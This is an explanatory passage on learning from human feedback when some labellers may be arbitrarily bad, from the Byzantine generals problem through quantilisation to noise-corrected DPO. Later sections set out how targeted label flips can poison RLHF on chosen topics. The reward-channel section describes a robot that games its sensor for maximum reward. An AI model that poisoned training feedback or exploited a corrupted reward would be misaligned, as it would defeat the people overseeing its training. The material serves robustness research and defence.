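# Byzantine operators: learning from human feedback when a source may be arbitrarily bad

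## What is a Byzantine operator?

A Byzantine operator is a person whose feedback trains a machine-learning system and may be anything, including whatever does the most harm. "Operator" here means anyone whose feedback the system uses as evidence of what it should do, such as a paid labeller who compares two chatbot answers, a user who votes an answer up or down, or a trainer who judges how a simulated robot moves. It does not mean a company that deploys a model. "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that may fail in any way. Research on Byzantine operators studies how much a system can learn from a group of people when some of them may be arbitrarily bad and nobody knows which.

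### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system using comparisons, which are judgements that one output or behaviour is better than another. It is useful when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a scoring rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used RLHF to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. The robot learned the backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

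In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, and then ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model, a function that scores answers, to these rankings. They then trained the policy, the rule by which the system answers, to score well by the reward model. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues stated that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large. Members of that group can therefore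 influence how the model behaves.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it between imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. A bad operator can corrupt little in that last stage, because a program can check the answers. RLHF covers style, tone and preferences that are hard to quantify, where people's judgments are often the only evidence.

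The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit a reward model, engineers choose the scores that make the collected comparisons most probable, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. They then train the policy to get a high expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty matters because the reward model is only accurate for answers like the ones people compared.

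Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the penalised objective: the best policy $\pi$ gives each answer its old probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescaled, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Turning this round expresses the reward through the policy:

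$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. This leaves a formula for the probability of each comparison in terms of the policy alone, so the engineers can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

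Both methods give the most weight to surprising comparisons. In the gradient of the loss, each comparison's weight equals the probability that the current model gave to the opposite answer. Suppose the model already scores the better answer 3 points higher. A comparison that confirms this has a weight of about 0.05, and one that contradicts it has a weight of about 0.95, some twenty times as much. This is sensible when operators are honest, because a surprise carries information, but false comparisons are weighted the same way. The weight never exceeds 1, which limits the damage any single comparison can do to the fit. Distributed training is more vulnerable in this respect. Its participants are computers that send long vectors of numbers, and *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) shows that one bad machine can force any update when the server merely averages the vectors.

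The standard pipeline allows for honest mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for inconsistent answers when two options are close. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the difference is obvious. That figure was about right. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports mistake rates of 5% to 10% among human labellers, which did little harm in most games but serious harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lists personal bias, ambiguous context and lack of training among the causes of wrong labels. Bradley-Terry also assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference, as a statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. These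 assumptions fairly accurately describe an honest operator, who reports what they think with some ordinary random error, but they don't cover someone who answers wrongly on exactly the comparisons that matter most.

### The Byzantine generals

A component that simply stops is the easy case for an engineer. The other components can detect the silence and work round it. A component that keeps running and sends conflicting information to different parts of the system is much harder to deal with. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, turned this case into a story. Several divisions of an army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors. Loyal generals follow the procedure; the traitors "may do anything they wish". (Lamport and colleagues first made the generals Albanian,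 thinking that no Albanian would be around to object. A colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.)

The problem reduces to a commander sending a single order to his lieutenants. The procedure must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With three generals, one traitor and unsigned messages, no procedure can do this. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, since he has to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has the same messages as before, an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat, so he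 must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack, so he must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

Adding generals doesn't help if a third of them are still traitors. If 3*m* generals could withstand *m* traitors, then three generals could withstand one traitor by each playing the parts of *m* generals, and we know three generals can't do that. Withstanding *m* traitors therefore takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. With one traitor, a commander and three lieutenants are enough. Each lieutenant tells the others what he heard from the commander, then takes the majority of the three reports he holds. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants each have two true reports out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the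 same three reports and reach the same decision.

The two-thirds requirement disappears if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order, and a commander who sends contradictory orders is caught because both orders carry his signature. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for signed messages can handle any number of traitors.

Neither version guarantees that the order is good. In the paper's discussion of real machines, the commander is an input device such as a radar, and a faulty radar may supply meaningless readings. A solution to the generals' problem only ensures that every processor uses the same reading. The engineer needs several radars to protect against a bad reading.

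### From generals to feedback

A learner that collects comparisons from many people has the several radars and no generals. Its operators all report to one place, so an operator cannot send one version to one recipient and a different version to another, and nobody has to agree with anybody. The difficulty is that the learner does not know the truth and has to infer it from the reports. Signatures are of little use for this. A genuine signature proves who sent a comparison, and the comparison may still be false. (Signatures do stop one person from posing as fifty.)

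The critical share of bad participants therefore rises from one third to one half. Suppose half the operators prefer A to B in every comparison and the other half prefer B to A. Either half could be the honest one, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. It must then produce the same result in both, and that result is wrong in one of them. When fewer than half the operators are bad, an honest majority that agrees can outvote the rest.

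*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) uses both thresholds in one design. The servers hold the model and must stay consistent with one another, so tolerating one bad server takes four servers in total. The workers only report to the servers, so three out of seven can be bad. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya also connect the two thresholds in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), where participants without a trusted server can simulate one among themselves if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a researcher on Byzantine learning, said in the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* that the limit may be a third, a half or a quarter, depending on the specification. The limit is one half for a trusted learner that has only the reports,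 and extra information can change it.

An honest majority also offers limited protection, because honest people disagree. If 70 of 100 operators are honest and split 40 to 30 in favour of A over B, the 30 Byzantine operators can vote for B and make it win 60 to 40. Lamport and colleagues accepted this risk for their generals because a small number of traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither plan is a bad one. That reasoning doesn't cover this example, because 30 in 100 is not a small number and 40 to 30 is not an almost even split.

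Liu and colleagues study agents who each have a cost function and want to minimise the total. A Byzantine agent can report any cost it likes, which makes that total meaningless, so they minimise the total cost of the honest agents instead. If *b* of the *k* agents are Byzantine, a learner can find the honest optimum exactly if and only if the agents' costs are redundant, meaning that removing up to *b* agents from any group of *k* − *b* doesn't move the group's best point. If removing them moves that point by up to some distance δ, a learner can still come within 2δ of the honest optimum, but no deterministic learner can guarantee better than δ. For human feedback, this means that the more the honest operators differ in what they want, the less precisely a learner can serve them once the group includes liars.

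### What the adversary can do

A claim that a learner is robust means little unless we know what it is robust against. The first thing to specify is the amount of bad feedback, which researchers measure in three ways that have no simple conversion between them. The Byzantine share β is the fraction of operators who are Byzantine. The corrupted fraction ε is the fraction of comparisons that are corrupted. The corruption budget *C* is the total number of items that an adversary may alter over a whole run. If everyone gives the same number of comparisons and Byzantine operators falsify all of theirs, β and ε are equal. They can differ when some operators give more comparisons than others. For example, if 95 honest operators give 100 comparisons each and 5 Byzantine operators give 1,000 each, all false, β is 5% and ε is about 34%. El Mhamdi gives a similar example, in which a few hyperactive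 accounts skew a video platform's recommendations in their favor. Unlike a group of Byzantine operators, an adversary with a fraction ε or a budget *C* can also corrupt a few comparisons from every operator, so that no operator's record looks especially bad.

Adversaries also differ in what they can change. Flipping a label means reversing someone's verdict on a pair of answers that the learner chose. Injecting data means supplying the prompt and the answers as well. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates the two and cites results in which an attacker may need a large poisoned set to mislead a learner by injection, but only a small one when choosing which labels to flip. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives the attacker both powers, allowing arbitrary corruption of a share ε of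 the whole data set. In real systems, people have different combinations of these powers. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. The prompts came largely from users of OpenAI's public interface, with a limit of 200 per account.

Byzantine operators are usually assumed to know the learning algorithm and everyone else's answers, which is the harshest assumption. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also specifies the order of events. The learner picks a policy, the policy produces a behaviour, and the learner fixes how much the coming label will count. The honest label appears only after that. The adversary then sees the label and decides whether to use one of its *C* flips on it, and the learner cannot ask again.

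An adversary who sees the answers before choosing which to flip can do the same damage with fewer flips. Suppose that 100 people compare A with B and 70 prefer A. An adversary who can read the answers can create a tie by flipping 20 of the 70. One who must choose blindly needs about 50 flips, because some will change answers that already favoured B. When feedback arrives during training, a false answer can also affect later questions. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the policy produces the clips that people compare next, so a false answer changes what they are asked to compare. A learner with a fixed data set avoids this problem, but it cannot ask for more evidence.

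The Byzantine assumption includes collusion, as El Mhamdi stresses. Bad operators who act separately may cancel one another out, but those who coordinate can all target the same few comparisons. One person with many accounts can coordinate them perfectly.

The definition doesn't depend on motive. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls a worker Byzantine whether it sabotages the learning "intentionally or inadvertently", and the same applies to people. A labeller who has misread the instructions and marks the worse answer every time, a hijacked account, and a deliberate saboteur all count. So does an operator who answers well for a year and then starts answering badly. The assumption describes what a guarantee has to withstand, and a guarantee that holds against the worst possible answers holds against all of these people at once. However, few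 real labellers know everyone else's answers, and a method designed to withstand one who does may be less accurate than it could have been. A self-interested operator, who misreports only to move the result towards their own preferences, is a milder case that calls for different tools.

### What counts as robust

A learner that ignores all its operators is immune to bad ones. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the example of a central machine that always outputs zero, which no Byzantine failure affects but which is useless. Anyone who claims robustness therefore has to state what the learner still achieves, and authors mean quite different things by "robustness".

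Liu and colleagues illustrate their problem with people choosing a place to meet. In a small version of it, four honest people live at numbers 10, 12, 14 and 16 of a long street and want to keep their total walk short. Any spot from 12 to 14 is best, with a total of 8. A fifth person, who is Byzantine, claims to live at number 10,000. The average of the five addresses is about 2,010. The median is 14, and it stays between 12 and 14 whatever the fifth person says, so it is always optimal for the honest people. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) defines robustness as a near-optimal result for the honest participants, meaning that the learner's expected loss on their data is within a stated distance of the lowest possible. The paper assumes throughout that fewer than half the participants are bad.

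If three Byzantine people on the street all claim to live at number 10,000, the median moves to 16 and the four honest people walk 12 in total, which is no longer optimal. The damage is bounded, because the liars cannot push the meeting past the last honest house. With four Byzantine people against four honest ones, the bound disappears, because the midpoint of the two middle addresses is above 5,000 and a bigger lie would move it further. The breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far, is one half for the median. A single liar can move the average arbitrarily far, however large the group.

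Some guarantees apply only to users who report truthfully. They suit systems that give each person a separate result, such as a recommender. The learner must give good recommendations only to truthful users, so it does not have to find one answer that serves the whole population.

Finally, a rule may be strategyproof, meaning that no operator gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) pursues this goal for RLHF and distinguishes it from work on adversarial corruption. The median is strategyproof when the number of people on the street is odd. The resident of number 16 gains nothing by claiming to live at 100, and claiming a house on the other side of the median can only move the meeting further away. But strategyproofness only prevents operators from gaining by misreporting, and a Byzantine operator may not be seeking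 gain. The three who claimed to live at number 10,000 moved the meeting from the honest optimum to number 16, even though the rule was strategyproof.

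## What can a learner do if its only operator is Byzantine?

A learner whose only operator may be Byzantine cannot guarantee a good result from feedback alone, because there is no honest majority to outvote that operator. In this section, robustness means a limit on regret that holds whatever the operator is like. Regret is the gap in true reward between the best available choice and the learner's choice. Without information beyond the operator's feedback, the learner cannot guarantee regret below half the range between the best and worst outcomes.

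### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose a learner must choose one of three answers, A, B or C. In the first world, their true scores are 3, 1 and 0, and the operator is honest but makes errors at the rates given by the Bradley-Terry model. The operator prefers A to B 88% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C 95% of the time.

In the second world the true scores are −3, −1 and 0, so C is the best answer and A the worst. This operator judges each pair as an honest person would and then reports the opposite. An honest judgement favours C over A 95% of the time, so the operator reports A over C 95% of the time, as in the first world. The other pairs match too, because for any scores $R$

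$$1-\sigma\big(-R(A)+R(B)\big)=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big).$$

As with the evenly split operators, the learner has the same data either way, so it must make the same choice.

| Learner's choice | Regret if the operator is honest | Regret if the operator inverts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The sum is the same in every row. If the learner chooses $x$, its regret is $\max R - R(x)$ in the first world and $R(x) - \min R$ in the second. These add up to the range, $\max R - \min R$, so at least one of the two regrets is half the range or more. Tossing a coin can make the expected regret equal in both worlds, but it doesn't reduce the sum. More comparisons don't help either, because they give a more precise estimate of the gaps between the scores but no evidence about the sign. The worst-case regret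 therefore can't fall below half the range, however much data the learner collects.

If an operator inverts every answer, a few trusted comparisons from another source let the learner detect the inversion and flip the answers back. But a Byzantine operator need not be consistent. If the learner asks 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, the operator may have inverted any subset of the answers, so more than a million sets of true answers fit the replies. A trusted answer to one question settles only that question, and an operator who knows which question the engineers will check can answer it truthfully and lie about the others.

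### Goals and errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the ambiguity can arise without malice, when an observer tries to infer what people want from what they do and people make systematic mistakes. The paper models a person as a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward function fits that behaviour, because some planner ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. This remains true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

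Their poker example shows how two reward functions that are exact negatives of each other can lead to the same action. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds four tens. That is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

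Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair $(p, R)$. Running $p$ on $R$ reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum: the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever they do, or is perfectly anti-rational and hates everything they do. Each adds only a line or two of code to a description of the behaviour.

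A learner also can't determine the sign of the reward function by preferring simpler explanations. Let $-p$ be the planner that, like the inverting operator, reverses the reward function and then plans as $p$ would. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, since the two reversals cancel, and its program is barely longer.

The result depends on the programming language. In a contrived language the sensible explanation could be a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations such as negation are short. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem of the sign doesn't depend on this conjecture.

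Armstrong and Mindermann discuss several solutions, each of which adds an assumption. The most common assumption, as in Bradley-Terry, is that people favour better options and otherwise err at random. This settles the sign by ruling out the inverting operator in advance, but it fails when errors are systematic, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Other researchers model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, which assumes that they know which biases to include. A learner can also fit the planner from data, either starting close to the random-error model or training on tasks where the true reward is known. The first method works if the person's behaviour is close to that model, and the second works if the person behaves the same way on new tasks. A Byzantine operator may do neither. Another proposal treats biases as a sensible use of limited brainpower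 in the environment where humans evolved, but Armstrong and Mindermann reject its premise that human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They show that the absurd explanations remain even when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three above, but it can't separate $(-p, -R)$ from $(p, R)$, because both divide their complexity in the same way. Looking inside the person is more promising. If Alice were a program, an engineer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the engineer would have to know what the program's variables mean, and nobody knows the equivalent for the human brain.

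Their preferred approach starts from the fact that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Observation alone cannot explain this agreement, so people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and engineers could build the same assumptions into a learner. One such assumption is that labellers usually try to pick the better answer. It is useful against bias because it is true of most labellers, but it is not true of the Byzantine operator.

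### A corrupted reward channel

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved the half-range result for an agent that acts over time. The agent moves between states, each with a true reward from 0 to 1, but a corruption function may have changed the reward it observes. The corruption may come from a bug, a broken sensor or a deceived supervisor. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

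If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is corrupted and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupted one.

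An agent that doubts the rewards it observes can still do badly, even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. They allowed only two corrupted states and made the environment easy, with plenty of high rewards and no traps. Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent settles in the state that shows 1. The same observations fit a world in which that state is actually worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is worth 1. In that world, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step, forever. With 100 states spaced evenly in the same way, it would lose 0.99 per step. Both agents can suffer this loss because neither can find out which states are corrupted.

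The agent learns about each state only while it is there, so when a corrupted state shows a high reward, nothing contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. In their model, corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on which state the report describes.

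They illustrate this with two states, at most one of them corrupted. In both states, the agent receives a report that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. The reports must be true, since otherwise both states would be corrupted. An ordinary agent would see only the 0 while in state 1 and the 1 while in state 2, which leaves three possible pairs of true rewards. In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupted, the agent can learn every true reward when it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, because the correct reports then form a majority. The average regret of the evidence-weighing agent that failed earlier now falls to zero over time.

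Decoupling can therefore help with a single operator who is bad only in certain circumstances. If someone hijacks an operator's account for at most two sessions, a learner that asks the same question in five sessions gets at least three honest replies, so the majority answer is right if honest replies agree. Decoupling doesn't help with an operator who lies the same way in every session. Everitt and colleagues note that the impossibility result applies again when every state may be corrupted consistently. They add that irrational or mistaken supervisors probably call for different assumptions from faulty sensors.

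### Quantilisation

Another approach is to assume that the scores may be wrong and limit how far the learner acts on them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this approach as quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

Quantilisation starts from a baseline that the engineers trust, such as the range of things a competent person does in the same situation. The learner ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction $f$, and chooses among them at random in the baseline's proportions. Restricting the choice in this way makes any action at most $1/f$ times as likely as before. If $h$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

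$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[h] \le \frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[h].$$

If the baseline leads to disaster one time in a million and $f$ is 1%, the quantiliser leads to disaster at most one time in 10,000. The scores don't appear in the bound, so it holds even if a Byzantine operator supplied all of them. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument because a baseline that the operator did not supply is extra information.

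The bound helps against rare disasters but does little about ordinary bad work. Suppose the true quality of the baseline's actions is spread evenly from 0 to 100. With $f$ at 10%, an accurate ranking gives an average quality of 95 and an exactly inverted one gives 5, compared with 50 if the learner ignores the operator. With $f$ at 50%, the two rankings give 75 and 25, so more protection means less benefit from good feedback. The learner also has to quantilise whole plans rather than each step separately. If it applies a 10% cut at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of steps can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the baseline.

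Everitt and colleagues adapted quantilisation to corrupted rewards. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If high rewards are plentiful and at most 0.1% of states are corrupted, its average regret is at most about 0.06. They tested it on a small grid where one tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and good tiles were worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard algorithm that maximises observed reward earned an average true reward of about 0.01. Quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, though individual runs varied widely. With only one good tile, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. This version needs most of the feedback to be correct, so a sole Byzantine operator defeats it. The bound from a trusted baseline still holds in that case.

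### A reversed sign

OpenAI researchers once accidentally trained a model on fully inverted feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how they were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. The model had 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Labellers chose the best of four continuations, under instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative even if it was cheerful.

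While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, presumably because the reward included a penalty for moving away from the original model, and reversing that penalty would have encouraged unnatural text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, and the two changes cancelled out. The penalty therefore still kept the text fluent, while the model learned to produce whatever the labellers liked least. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

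The labellers in this case were honest, but because the reward was reversed, the more consistently they rejected explicit text, the more strongly the reward favoured it. The penalty was a weak safeguard because it allowed large changes. In normal runs of this task, the researchers let the model move 10 nats (the penalty's unit of distance) from the original. A model can stay within that limit while producing only one kind of text, even if the original produced that kind just once in 22,000 attempts. This is like quantilising with $f$ at 1/22,000, which gives very little protection.

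The bug was also much easier to spot than careful sabotage would be, because anyone who read a few samples would have known that something was wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller halt a bad training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker on an assembly line stop production.

### What can break the tie

The learner needs something that differs between the two worlds, and the simplest candidate is a prior belief about the operator. If 95% of operators are honest and the rest invert everything, choosing A in the opening example has an average regret of 0.15, compared with 1.5 for the coin toss. Ordinary RLHF relies on a belief of this kind. When the operator is honest, a learner that trusts it has no regret, while one that hedges with the coin toss gives up half the range. The belief has to come from outside the feedback, because the answers would be the same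 in both worlds and even a million comparisons would leave the 95% unchanged.

A second channel can supply evidence that the operator doesn't control. If two sources disagree, the learner can tell that something is wrong but not which one to believe, so it needs three sources to withstand one bad one, and three times the labelling if it asks all of them every question. The larger problem is that honest people disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues checked their data, two of the researchers picked the same continuation as happiest 62% of the time, and a researcher and a paid labeller did so 44% of the time. Picking at random would produce 25% agreement. A system that treated every disagreement as sabotage would have raised the alarm on more than half of the questions it put to a researcher and a labeller who were both honest.

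A learner can avoid this problem by using checkable outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, where they exist. If the operator is honest, the main drawback is the time and money spent on checking, plus some risk that the learner will favour what is easy to check over what the operator rightly values. If the operator is Byzantine, the checks protect the learner only on the questions they cover. Even a small set of verified labels can help a great deal, but only if the operator can't recognise the questions behind them. Ziegler and colleagues' contractor, Scale AI, mixed questions with agreed answers into the labellers' work. These looked like the other questions at first, but they used text from the original model, so they became recognisable as training changed the model's style.

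The last option is a safe default that no feedback can override, such as a ban on certain outputs, a quantiliser's baseline or a rule that the system stops when in doubt. This limits the harm without anyone having to decide whether the operator is honest. The drawback is that an honest operator can't override it either, even when the default is wrong. In the quantilising example with $f$ at 10%, the safe default reduced quality by 5 points out of 100. An Andon cord has a different drawback, because the decision to pull it is itself feedback. A Byzantine labeller could stop every training run, which is tolerable only if stopping is safe and the engineers can accept the delay.

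## Why is deliberate corruption worse than random error?

Random errors weaken the evidence throughout a set of comparisons, while deliberate errors can reverse it wherever the adversary chooses. More data makes up for weakened evidence but usually can't undo a reversal. In this section, a learner is robust to random error if, given enough comparisons, it learns the same scores it would have learned without the errors.

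### Random flips

Suppose each label flips with probability η, whatever the question and whoever answered it. If people prefer A to B with probability $p$, a recorded label favours A when it favoured A and survived, or favoured B and flipped. The probability of that is

$$(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p.$$

With $p$ = 0.73 and η = 0.2, the result is 63.8%, so A is still ahead. The errors multiply its lead over an even split by 1 − 2η, which reduces it from 23 points to 13.8. A stays ahead at any η below one half.

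The chance variation in a tally shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead 0.6 times as large takes about 1/0.36, or 2.8, times as many labels to establish. In general, a flip rate of η multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 25 at a flip rate of 40% and 100 at 45%.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved a more general version of this. The paper imagines a customs official who uses the results of thorough searches to learn to recognise smugglers by sight. Suppose 20% of the recorded results are wrong at random. The correct rule then disagrees with 20% of the records, while a rule that misjudges 20% of travellers disagrees with 32%. With enough records, the official can find a good rule by choosing the one with the fewest disagreements, though finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation. The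 official needn't know the error rate, only that it is below one half.

Angluin and Laird contrast random errors with malicious ones, where an adversary supplies some of the examples and chooses both the traveller and the verdict. They cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no learner can succeed once the share of malicious examples reaches its target error rate. An official who wants to misjudge at most 1% of travellers can cope with random errors in 40% of the records, but not with malicious errors in 1%.

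### Correcting for a known flip rate

Random flips preserve the order of two answers but distort their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, flips that lower a 73% preference to 63.8% shrink the score gap from 1 to 0.57. Larger gaps shrink more, so the same flips reduce a gap of 3 to 1.2. Training weighs the scores against a penalty for moving away from the original model, so smaller gaps produce a policy that stays closer to that model.

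Engineers who know the flip rate can correct for it. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) adapted to DPO a method that Natarajan and colleagues had proposed for ordinary classification in 2013. Let $L_{\text{rec}}$ be the loss on a label as recorded and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss if it were reversed. The corrected loss is

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{rec}}-\eta\,L_{\text{rev}}}{1-2\eta}.$$

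Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. Suppose the true label favours A and the model scores A one point above B. The loss is then 0.31 on the true label and 1.31 on the opposite label. With η = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 if the label was not flipped (80% of the time) and 1.65 if it was (20%), so the average is 0.31.

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the corrected method needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels. Their guarantee for the policy's reward applies only to policies whose scores are linear in fixed features, and it requires comparisons that represent well the behaviours the learner must choose between. They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that continued film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 10,000 training comparisons, each flipped with 40% probability.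 Ordinary DPO earned an average reward of 0.88, down from 0.99 on clean labels, and the correction restored it to 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The theory assumes that the flip rate is known, but in practice engineers would have to tune it.

### The same number of flips, chosen

Suppose 1,000 comparisons are spread evenly over ten topics, and each topic splits 73 to 27 in favour of the better answer. If 24 labels flip at random (a corrupted fraction ε of 2.4%), each topic ends at roughly 72 to 28. If an adversary with the same ε instead flips 24 majority labels on one topic, that topic ends at 49 to 51, and the learner ranks the worse answer higher there.

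Part of this advantage comes from concentrating the flips on one topic, and the rest comes from flipping only labels that favour the better answer. If all 24 random flips had fallen on that topic, its labels would still have ended at about 62 to 38. A similar effect occurs in DPO. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) showed that each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount for the same kind of linear policy, so an adversary can choose flips whose shifts add up. The number of flips needed grows at least in proportion to how strongly the honest data pull against the adversary's target. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses labels on only one topic, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences there.

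The noise correction doesn't help on the attacked topic, because it moves every observed percentage further from one half, and 49% is already on the wrong side. With an assumed noise rate of η = 0.2, 49% becomes 48.3%. The correction also multiplies each flipped label's influence on the fit by 1/(1 − 2η), which is 5 at an assumed rate of 40%.

Thin coverage makes an attack cheaper. An eleventh topic might have only ten comparisons, split 7 to 3, and three flips would make it 4 to 6. If a topic makes up a share $s$ of the data and a fraction $p$ of its honest labels favour the better answer, an adversary can reverse it whenever

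$$\varepsilon > s\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

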